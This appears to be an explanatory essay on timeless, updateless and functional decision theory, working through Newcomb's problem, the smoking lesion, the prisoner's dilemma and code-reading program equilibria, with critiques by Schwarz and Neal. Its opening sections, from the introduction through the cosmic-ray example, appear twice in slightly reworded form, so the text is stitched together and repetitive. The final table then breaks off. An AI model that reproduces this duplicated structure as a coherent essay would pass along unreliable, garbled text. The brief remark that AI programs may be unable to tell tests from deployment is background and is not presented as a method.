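# Timeless and updateless decision theory: choosing for correlated copies and predicting what AI systems will choose

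## The two older theories and the problems that divide them

Timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are theories of rational choice for agents whose decisions others can predict or duplicate. An agent that follows TDT chooses as if it were setting the output of the computation it runs, everywhere that computation runs. An agent that follows UDT sticks to the plan that looked best before any evidence came in. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI, proposed TDT. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed UDT. Both were responding to a long philosophical dispute between causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). These older theories recommend the same choice in almost all everyday situations. They recommend different choices when an agent's act is a sign of something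 it does not cause.

### Expected utility and the word "if"

A utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of the outcomes it might lead to, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If a coin toss pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails, and the agent cares only about money, the toss has an expected utility of 5. Followers of CDT and of EDT both choose the act with the highest expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the shared rule in a form close to this:

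EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of o, and P(o if a) is the probability of o in the hypothetical case where the agent does a. The two theories differ only in what "if" means here.

Under EDT, "if" means "given that". The agent looks at the cases in which she does a and asks how common o is among them:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

In words, she chooses the act that would be the best news. Under CDT the agent asks what would follow if something reached in from outside and set her act to a, while everything the act does not cause stayed as it was:

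U(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

In words, she chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation.

An example from Yudkowsky and Soares separates the evidential and causal readings. An agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. On the evidential reading, anyone who learned that she took the $1 would guess that she had a good reason, perhaps that a strange man nearby was paying $1,000 for single dollars. On the causal reading, if there is no such man, taking the $1 would leave her $99 poorer than taking the $100.

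The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who formalized causal claims with causal graphs. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. As Sjölander (2026) explains in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, each node has an equation that sets its value from the nodes that point to it and a random term for whatever the graph leaves out. To intervene on a variable, one deletes its equation and substitutes the chosen value wherever the variable appears in the others. This may change the variable's effects, but not its causes. Observing a variable leaves its equation in place, so an observation can be evidence about causes as well as effects. For instance, low air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm. Seeing the needle fall is evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing it down by hand doesn't affect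 the weather. An EDT agent treats her own act as an observation, like seeing the needle fall, while a CDT agent treats hers as an intervention, like pushing it down.

### Newcomb's problem

The two theories give different answers to a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb, which Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent can take two boxes or only the second. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque. A predictor with a good record has already forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left box B empty if it predicted that she would take both. Nothing can now change what is in the boxes.

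| | Predictor expected box B alone | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let p be the probability that the forecast is right, the same for people who take one box and people who take two. An EDT agent then calculates:

V(one box) = p × 1,000,000

V(both boxes) = p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − p × 1,000,000

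Taking one box has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000 × p is more than 1,001,000, or when p is above 0.5005. The statistician Radford Neal does the same calculation in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) for a predictor who is right 90% of the time, and gets $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both.

For a CDT agent the accuracy drops out. In her causal graph some earlier state of her mind has an arrow to the prediction and another to her act. Intervening on the act cuts the arrow into it, so the chance that box B is full, call it q, is the same whatever she does:

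U(one box) = q × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking one at any q, and therefore at any p. Philosophers call this a dominance argument, because the act is better in every state of the world that the agent cannot influence.

A predictor barely better than chance is thus enough to make the theories disagree. The threshold depends on the prizes. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives it as (1 + r)/2, where r is the small prize divided by the large one, so if box B is worth only ten times as much as box A, the threshold is 0.55. People seem to require higher accuracy before they find taking one box intuitive. Nozick presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everybody would take both boxes, though Neal thinks that many would still take one.

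The evidential calculation also assumes that the agent knows nothing about herself that bears on the forecast. Neal discusses a story in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all her fellow students take both boxes. She can therefore work out before choosing that box B is empty. The predictor's general record is then no longer evidence of what she would get by one-boxing, so an EDT agent in her place also takes both boxes.

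The usual argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers leave rich. Causal theorists answer that the predictor has decided to reward irrational people, which proves nothing about what is rational. Sjölander considers a policy-maker who could teach a whole population either CDT or EDT, where Δ is the amount by which teaching CDT rather than EDT raises the chance of a two-box forecast. Compared with EDT, teaching CDT gains each person $1,000 from box A and loses them an average of Δ × $1,000,000 from box B, so it leaves the population poorer whenever Δ is more than 0.001. EDT is therefore the better theory to teach if the predictor can detect how people reason, but if the predictor goes by age and education alone, Δ may be zero and CDT is better. That settles which theory one would want people to have, which is not obviously the same question as what to do once the boxes are full.

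In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39% of respondents favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one. Neal thinks taking both is right in every version of the problem that could really happen, where the predictor works from statistical patterns. He argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, so a participant could not tell whether she was the person or the simulation. Since the simulation's choice causes the money to appear, even CDT would then favour taking one box.

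### The smoking lesion

Newcomb's problem alone might persuade someone impressed by the money to adopt EDT. The standard case against EDT goes back to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In a 1980 passage reprinted in Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, Skyrms imagined a lesion in the artery wall that hardens the arteries and also makes people eat more cholesterol, and concluded that a man who believed this should accept the Eggs Benedict. Skyrms added a suggestion by the statistician R. A. Fisher that a common genetic cause might lie behind both smoking and lung cancer. Fisher's suggestion was false, but it became the basis of the smoking lesion problem, which imagines a world where it is true.

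Yudkowsky and Soares put numbers on the smoking lesion problem. People with the lesion love smoking, and 99% of them get a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. Smoking itself does no harm. The agent values smoking at 1,000 and escaping the cancer at 1,000,000, and she cannot tell whether she has the lesion. If she takes smoking as proof of the lesion and abstaining as proof of its absence, smoking has an evidential value of 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000, and abstaining has a value of 990,000. The EDT agent therefore abstains. These values are the same as in Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor. The CDT agent reasons that smoking cannot change whether she has the lesion and is worth 1,000 to her either way, so she smokes. Most people who accept the set-up think she is right.

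In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) prefers a version without the distraction of real cigarettes, and it makes the EDT agent look worse. A gene causes both throat abscesses and a habit of chewing gum, and the gum protects the throat. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers die. Chewing lowers the death rate in both groups, but it is also evidence of having the gene, so an agent that chooses whatever would be the best news refuses to chew.

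Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence", developed by the philosopher Ellery Eells. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, an agent who notices the want already has the evidence that she has the lesion. Smoking gives her no further evidence, so she may as well smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares largely concede the point. They call the problem "badly confused", because it asks people to choose while ignorant of their own desires, and because in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke and the correlation would vanish. But they think EDT's underlying fault remains, and offer a plainer case. An agent may take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes her brain and makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, and she then needs a $1,000 hospital check. If she follows EDT and is nearly sure she will take the $1, she treats taking the $100 as a sign that a ray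 has hit her, so she takes the $1. I find it hard to see how the tickle defence could help in this case.

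## The two older theories and the problems that divide them

Timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are theories of rational choice for agents whose decisions others can predict or duplicate. An agent that follows TDT chooses as if it were setting the output of its computation everywhere that computation runs. An agent that follows UDT keeps to the plan that looked best before it received any evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, proposed TDT. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed UDT. Both were responding to a long philosophical dispute between causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). These older theories agree about almost every ordinary choice, but they disagree when an agent's act is a sign of something the act does not cause.

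### Expected utility and the word "if"

A utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of the outcomes it might lead to, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If a coin toss pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails, and the agent cares only about money, the toss has an expected utility of 5. Followers of CDT and of EDT both choose the act with the highest expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the shared rule in a form close to this:

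EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(o if a) is its probability in the hypothetical case where the agent does a. The two theories differ only in how they interpret the "if".

Under EDT, "if" means "given that". The agent looks at the cases in which she does a and asks how common o is among them:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

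In words, she chooses the act that would be the best news. Under CDT the agent asks what would follow if something reached in from outside and set her act to a, while everything the act does not cause stayed as it was:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

In words, she chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation.

An example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows how the evidential and causal readings differ. An agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. On the evidential reading, anyone who learned that she took the $1 would guess that she had a good reason, perhaps that a man nearby was paying $1,000 for single dollars. If there is no such man, taking the $1 leaves her $99 poorer than taking the $100 would, which is the causal reading.

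The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who used causal graphs to make causal claims precise. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) explains that each node's value is fixed by an equation, which combines the values of the nodes that point into it with a random term for whatever the graph leaves out. To intervene on a variable, one deletes its equation and puts the chosen value into the others. This may change the variable's effects, but not its causes. Observing a variable leaves its equation in place, so we can learn about its causes as well as its effects. For instance, low air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm. Seeing the needle fall is evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing it down by hand doesn't affect the weather.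 An EDT agent treats her own act as an observation, like seeing the needle fall, while a CDT agent treats it as an intervention, like pushing the needle.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle that divides the two theories, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent can take both of two boxes or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. A predictor with a good record has already forecast her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if the forecast was that she would take only that box, and left it empty if the forecast was that she would take both. Nothing can now change what is in the boxes.

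| | Predictor expected box B alone | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let p be the probability that the forecast is right, the same for people who take one box and people who take two. An EDT agent then calculates:

EU(one box) = p × 1,000,000

EU(both boxes) = p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − p × 1,000,000

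Taking one box has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000 × p is more than 1,001,000, so the predictor's accuracy, p, must be above 0.5005. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) calculates that with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the expected payoff is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both.

For a CDT agent the accuracy drops out. In her causal graph some earlier state of her mind has an arrow to the prediction and another to her act. Intervening on the act cuts the arrow into it, so the chance that box B is full, call it q, is the same whatever she does:

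EU(one box) = q × 1,000,000

EU(both boxes) = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one at any q, and therefore at any p. Philosophers call this a dominance argument because taking both is better in every state of the world that the agent cannot influence.

A predictor only slightly more accurate than a coin flip is thus enough to divide the theories. The threshold depends on the prizes. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives it as (1 + r)/2, where r is the small prize divided by the large one, so the threshold is 0.55 if box B is worth only ten times as much as box A. People may find taking one box intuitive only at a higher accuracy. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, but Neal thinks many would still take one.

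The evidential calculation also holds only if the agent knows nothing about herself that bears on the prediction. Neal discusses a story in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all her fellow students take both boxes, so she can work out that box B is empty before she chooses. The predictor's general record is then no longer evidence of what she would get by one-boxing, and an EDT agent in her place would also take both boxes.

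The usual argument for taking one box is that one-boxers leave rich. Causal theorists answer that the predictor has decided to reward irrational people, which proves nothing about what is rational. Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who could teach a whole population either CDT or EDT. Let Δ be the amount by which teaching CDT rather than EDT raises the chance of a two-box forecast. Each person taught CDT gains $1,000 from box A but loses, on average, Δ × $1,000,000 from box B, so the CDT population ends up poorer whenever Δ is more than 0.001. If the predictor uses only age and education, Δ may be zero, which would make CDT the better theory to teach. EDT is probably better if the predictor can detect how people reason. This comparison settles which theory one would want people to have, but that may be a different question from what to do once the boxes are full.

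In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39% of the philosophers who answered favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one. Neal holds that taking both is right in every version possible with present technology, where the predictor works from statistical patterns. A nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. If such a simulation is conscious, a participant cannot tell whether she is the person or the simulation. In that case even CDT favours taking one box, because the simulation's choice causes the money to appear.

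### The smoking lesion

If Newcomb's problem were the only test, a person impressed by the money might adopt EDT. The standard case against EDT goes back to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In a 1980 passage reprinted in Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, Skyrms imagined a lesion in the artery wall that hardens the arteries and also makes people eat more cholesterol. He concluded that a man who believed this should accept an offer of Eggs Benedict. Skyrms also cited the statistician R. A. Fisher's suggestion that smoking and lung cancer might both be effects of a common genetic cause. Fisher was wrong, but the smoking lesion problem developed from imagining a world in which he was right.

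Yudkowsky and Soares give numbers for the smoking lesion problem. People with the lesion love smoking, and 99% of them get a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. Smoking itself does no harm. The agent values smoking at 1,000 and escaping the cancer at 1,000,000, and cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Suppose she takes smoking as proof of the lesion and abstaining as proof of its absence. The evidential value of smoking is then 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000, or 11,000, and that of abstaining is 990,000, so the EDT agent abstains. Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor has the same figures. The CDT agent reasons that smoking cannot change whether she has the lesion and is worth 1,000 to her either way. She therefore smokes, which looks sensible within the story.

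In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) prefers a version with chewing gum, which avoids the distraction of real cigarettes and makes the EDT agent look worse. A gene causes both throat abscesses and a habit of chewing gum, and the gum protects the throat. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing lowers the risk of death in both groups, but it is also evidence of having the gene, so an EDT agent chooses not to chew.

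Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence", which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, an agent who notices that desire already has evidence that she has the lesion. Smoking gives her no further evidence, so she may as well smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares largely concede the point. They call the problem "badly confused", because it requires people to choose while ignorant of their own desires, and because in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke and the correlation would vanish.

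They hold that EDT still has the underlying fault, though, and offer a simpler case. An agent may take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes her brain and makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, after which she needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she is nearly sure she will take the $1, then taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray had hit her, so her expectation leads her to make the silly choice of taking the $1.

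Nozick had challenged one-boxers to name the difference between Newcomb's problem and cases like the lesion, since one-boxing and abstaining both give up a sure gain for the sake of something the agent cannot affect. Yudkowsky begins his answer by asking which commitments a CDT agent would make in advance. Before the predictor examines her, she would bind herself to take only box B, because the commitment would cause a favourable forecast. She would not bind herself never to chew gum, because no commitment would alter her genes. So the cases differ even for a causal theorist, and the agent who does best overall takes one box and chews the gum. Neither older theory, in its standard form, gives both answers. TDT does, because it treats the forecast, but not the gene, as depending on the agent's computation.

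### The prisoner's dilemma and the newer theories

The prisoner's dilemma has a second player instead of a predictor. The two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects gets 5 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. If the players are strangers whose choices carry no information about each other, CDT and EDT agents both defect and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both cooperated. Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, credits the dilemma to Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of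 the RAND Corporation, who found it in 1950, and the name to Albert Tucker.

Ten years after Nozick's paper, Lewis pointed out that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. If each prisoner can take or leave $1,000, and receives $1,000,000 only if the other leaves the $1,000, then each plays the predictor in the other's problem. Lewis would defect even against a perfect replica. Hofstadter (1983) wrote *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* for players who would cooperate. The argument for this "superrationality", quoted in the LessWrong post *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, is that if reasoning leads me to cooperate, it will lead everyone who reasons as I do to cooperate. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai published the first version of UDT in August 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky had started. In February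 2010 Dai revised it so that the agent chooses among whole policies, which are rules that assign an action to every observation the agent might make. Yudkowsky's paper on TDT, which presents the theory as a formal version of superrationality, came out in 2010. Functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT, followed in October 2017.

Much of this work came from people thinking about AI, because a computer program can face something close to Newcomb's problem in routine testing. Neal quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed's remark that the problem is a science-fictional situation no real person will ever face. But a program's owner can run many copies of it, erase its memory or inspect its source code, as *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) points out. If the tests resemble the program's normal surroundings, it may be unable to tell whether it is in one. A rival with the source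 code can also predict what the program will do. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies games in which one player can pay a fee to simulate the other and learn its move in advance.

Players that can read each other's code can cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with neither having a reason to switch strategies. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) lists readable code among the ways AI agents may differ strategically from humans, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) examines programs designed for this setting. A "CliqueBot" reads its opponent's code, cooperates if the code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBots, each gets 3. A player who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1. However, a CliqueBot defects even if its opponent's code differs only trivially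 from its own. Another design avoids this problem by cooperating outright with some small probability, and otherwise simulating its opponent and copying the simulated move. When two such programs play, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until a simulated program cooperates outright and the chain ends.

CDT can handle those examples on its own, because a programmer who changes one program also changes what the other reads or simulates. It runs into trouble when the program itself decides and no signal passes between the copies. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of whether a robot should act as though its decisions also control a second robot with the same source code and experiences. A CDT agent answers no, because neither robot's action causes the other's. An EDT agent answers yes, but the same reasoning would also lead it to refuse the gum.

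## How timeless decision theory makes a choice

CDT recognizes only causal links between events. TDT adds a second kind of link, in which two events may be correlated because both depend on the output of the same computation. Yudkowsky argues that even an observer with no choice to make needs this second kind of link to predict how ordinary machines will behave.

### Two calculators and one sum

Suppose one calculator is in Mongolia and another is on Neptune, and both are about to multiply 678 by 987. They will finish at the same moment, so no signal can pass between them. An observer has inspected every transistor in both and is sure that they work. She has not done the multiplication herself, but a reliable source has told her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she gives each a 50% probability.

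She knows that the two displays will match. If she treated them as independent, she would have to give a probability of 25% to Mongolia showing 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168, and her bets would show that she doesn't. She might pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if Mongolia shows 669,186, and another $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if Neptune shows 669,168. But she wouldn't pay even ten cents for a ticket that wins $100 if both happen.

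An ordinary causal graph cannot represent this knowledge. It can include an arrow to each calculator from the factory that made them both, but once the observer has inspected the calculators, learning about the factory would tell her nothing more, and the graph then makes the displays independent. That would be correct for two dice, since a complete inspection of one die and its surroundings leaves nothing to learn from the other. With the calculators, however, she is unsure about arithmetic, and inspecting the transistors doesn't settle that unless she also works out the sum.

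Yudkowsky adds a node for the output of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. The observer can't see this node directly, but she can learn its value by reading one display or doing the multiplication on a third calculator. She then knows what to expect on any display she hasn't read. A cosmic ray could still make one calculator go wrong, but that error would be no evidence about the other. The node represents the observer's uncertainty about the product, which follows the same rules as uncertainty about a cause. Yudkowsky does not claim that numbers physically affect the calculators.

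The new node stands for a computation, which is more specific than an algorithm. Multiplication is an algorithm whose output varies with its inputs, while 678 × 987 is a computation that always has the same output. Two agents who share a method of deciding may therefore choose differently if they start from different information.

### The steps, and Newcomb's problem

TDT treats the agent's own decision like the sum. Her decision is the output of some computation, she does not yet know what the output will be, and the computation may run in more than one place. The procedure is as follows:

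1. Draw a causal graph of the situation.
2. Add a node for the abstract computation that produces the decision.
3. Draw an arrow from this node to every place where the computation runs, including the agent's own act.
4. Set the node to one of its possible outputs and follow the arrows to see what changes.
5. Work out the expected utility of the result, then do the same for each of the other outputs.
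6. Return the output with the highest expected utility.

Yudkowsky applies these steps to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has no mysterious powers. Andy is a person whose mind runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. the experimenters copy him, put the copy through the whole experiment, and place $1,000,000 in box B if the copy takes only that box. When Andy makes his own choice at 8 a.m., the contents of the box are already fixed, as causal theorists require.

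The graph has an arrow from Andy's state at 7 a.m. to the copy and another to Andy at 8 a.m. The added node represents the output of Andy's decision computation and has arrows to the copy's choice and to Andy's. If Andy sets this node to "one box", the copy takes one box, box B is full, and he leaves with $1,000,000. If he sets it to "two boxes", the copy takes both, box B is empty, and he leaves with $1,000. He therefore takes one box.

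A CDT agent in Andy's place would imagine changing only the choice at 8 a.m., not the copy's. Yudkowsky compares this to imagining that 678 × 987 has different values in Mongolia and on Neptune. He adds that the CDT agent treats himself as a special case. After watching a thousand games, the agent will confidently predict that the next person to take one box will find it full, but for his own choice he uses a graph without that connection. A TDT agent uses the same graph for herself as for anyone else.

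The predictor could leave out details that make no difference to Andy's choice, such as the colour of the walls, instead of running an exact copy. The young Gauss similarly found the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one at a time. To model a predictor who sometimes errs, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the forecast and attaches a probability that the two agree. He admits that this is "somewhat ad-hoc", since causal graphs are not an obvious tool for handling uncertainty about mathematics.

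### Why the same steps lead to chewing gum

Yudkowsky calls the chewing gum case "Solomon's Problem", after an older version about King Solomon. In it, chewing gum is evidence of a harmful gene, and the question is whether TDT will refuse the gum for the same reason that it takes one box.

Yudkowsky imagines that the gene affects how people decide, so that the correlation survives once people have read the research. People without the gene run an evidential computation that outputs "avoid gum", and carriers run a different computation that outputs "chew". The gene has an arrow to the throat and another to the act, because it determines which computation controls the act. It has no arrow to the output of either computation, just as nothing in the factory can change the product of 678 and 987. Neither computation has an arrow to the gene.

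When the agent sets her node to "avoid gum", the probability that she has the gene therefore doesn't change. She only loses the gum's protection for her throat, which raises her risk of death whether or not she is a carrier. So she chews gum, as a CDT agent would. The evidential agent refuses gum in the hope that she will turn out to be one of the healthy people. But if everyone who ran her computation refused gum, carriers would refuse it too, and refusing would no longer be a sign of good health.

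TDT gives different answers to the two problems only because the agent draws the arrows differently. It provides no independent way to find out where the arrows belong, so an agent who mistook a gene for a predictor would follow all six steps correctly and still make the wrong choice.

### The formula for functional decision theory

The 2010 paper describes the core of the procedure in words. Yudkowsky put off a full formal version because he wanted to add steps related to "ratifiability", the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea that a choice should still look best to someone who has settled on it. Yudkowsky and Soares drop those steps and give an equation for FDT, which we can write like this:

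FDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do(F = a))

- P is the agent's set of probabilities, including probabilities for the outputs of mathematical functions.
- G is her graph, which shows logical links as well as causal ones.
- x is what she has observed.
- F is the node for the output of FDT itself when it runs on P, G and x.
- do(F = a) means setting that node to the action a and following the arrows, as in Pearl's method.
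- V is the utility of the outcome, and E is its average in the hypothetical case.
- argmax_a picks the action a that makes this average highest.

F refers to the result of the calculation that the agent is carrying out. This doesn't create a vicious circle, because she needs only a label for the result, and she can have one before she knows what the result is.

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, setting F to "one box" gives a 99% chance that box B is full, and setting it to "two boxes" gives a 1% chance. The expected payoffs are therefore the same as in EDT's calculation, and FDT takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an FDT agent shouldn't take both boxes even though she knows she will take one and can therefore be nearly certain that the money is there. When she considers taking both, she has to imagine FDT giving a different output, and in that case the predictor would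 probably have left box B empty.

In this form of the smoking lesion problem, only people with the lesion enjoy smoking. The decision function then has two versions, one for each set of tastes, and the agent can't tell which she is running. If p is her probability of having the lesion, the version for people who enjoy smoking calculates that smoking is better by p × 1,000, because it controls her act only if she has the lesion. Her chance of cancer is the same whether or not that version chooses smoking, so she smokes.

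FDT agrees with both older theories whenever the agent's act itself causes everything that correlates with it.

TDT links the places where the same computation runs, and treats imperfect forecasts as an awkward extra. FDT starts from a broader relation, logical dependence, which Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. A forecast depends logically on an agent's decision function if a different output from the function would have meant a different forecast. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe copies down what a calculator in Paris shows, her notes depend on its output both causally and logically. But if that calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors don't depend on each other, because buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo.

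An FDT agent uses what she observes to select which node to set, rather than to update her probabilities as a CDT agent does. This brings FDT close to choosing a policy in advance, and Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses policies directly.

Neither paper explains how to find the logical links. Pearl worked out how to infer causal links from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical dependence, so FDT takes the graph as given. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. It is also unclear what it means to suppose that a fixed function had a different output.

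### Whether these agents end up richer

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers obtain more utility than followers of other theories. This argument is usually called "Why Ain'cha Rich?", after the title of a 1981 article by Lewis that *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) cites.

XOR blackmail, a puzzle from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, is meant to show a flaw in EDT. A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will not pay. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because paying would be proof that she has no termites. But people who would pay have termites just as often as people who would refuse, and they lose $1,000 whenever they don't have termites. CDT and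 FDT agents both refuse. The tickle defence does not help EDT here, since the EDT agent pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly.

One argument against CDT uses a story about Death, who keeps an appointment book based on perfect predictions. An agent meets Death in Damascus and learns that he will come for her tomorrow. She can stay or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and she values survival at $1,000,000. An FDT agent accepts that Death will be wherever she goes, so she stays and saves the $1,000. A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so whichever city she expects to choose, the other looks safer.

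Yudkowsky and Soares then offer her a truly random coin for $1. Death cannot predict the coin, so using it would give her a 50% chance of survival. The CDT agent declines, because by her method of calculation she already has at least a 50% chance without it. This seems to me more damaging than two-boxing, since she turns down the coin while believing that she will otherwise die.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disputes these verdicts in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he explains why he recommended major revisions when he refereed the paper for a journal. He knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a bad answer. He also argues that FDT agents do better only if the comparison counts the fact that they tend to face fuller boxes. Once a person faces a particular pair of boxes, she gets $1,000 more by taking both, whatever they contain.

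Schwarz agrees that this second way of scoring makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. But he would keep CDT and change the agent's goals. A CDT agent who cares as much about her twin's prison sentence as about her own will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that problem practically never arises.

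He also describes a case in which FDT seems to make its followers worse off. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant having no children, the man might well never have been born, and he would rather exist in misery than not exist. Under FDT, he should therefore have children. A CDT agent in his position has none and is happier.

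A reader objected that if each generation is certain to choose as the last did, some ancestor must have had children for no reason, so the story could never begin. Schwarz answered that he had meant a father who probably, but not certainly, chose as his son does. He said he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in that version.

### What counts as a fair problem

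No decision theory can win in every situation. A mind reader could pay $1,000,000 to people who follow EDT and nothing to anyone else, or she could reward people who follow "alphabetical decision theory", which always picks the act whose name comes first in the alphabet. Causal theorists say that the predictor in Newcomb's problem likewise rewards people for following a particular theory. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reason.

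Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem, and they restrict their claim to fair problems in which the agent's beliefs are accurate. They say they have found no intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. But they have no formal definition of fairness, and they point out a difficulty. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on actions, yet the FDT agent always loses, while followers of other theories may escape. Yudkowsky and Soares would compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent who must act differently from a copy of himself to avoid punishment, but they know of no general way to pair problems for such comparisons.

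Schwarz objects that different decision theories can interpret the word "depends" differently. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the payoff depends partly on what is in box B, which the agent cannot control. An evidential theorist can interpret dependence in terms of evidence, and then EDT will often do best. FDT does best across fair problems only if "depends" includes logical dependence, which is the point in dispute. I think this objection succeeds. The fairness condition helps explain which problems FDT is meant for, but it isn't a neutral way to judge between the theories.

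### A predictor who sorts people into categories

The appeal to riches looks different when the predictor knows nothing about how people reason. Neal describes a predictor who could exist today. The predictor sorts people into sixteen categories using four traits, such as whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall, and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. She first learns how people in each category choose by running trial rounds on people she has deceived about her accuracy.

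Neal works through a simple example with two categories. If the predictor always forecasts the more common choice in a person's category, she is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. By randomizing some of her forecasts she can be right about 77% of each, which is easily enough to make EDT and CDT disagree. With Newcomb's prizes, Neal's figures give these average winnings:

| | Share of population | Share who take one box | Chance that box B is full | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average |
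|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 80% | 5% | 13.9% | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Category 2 | 20% | 55% | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | 100% | 15% | 31% | about $770,000 | about $231,000 |

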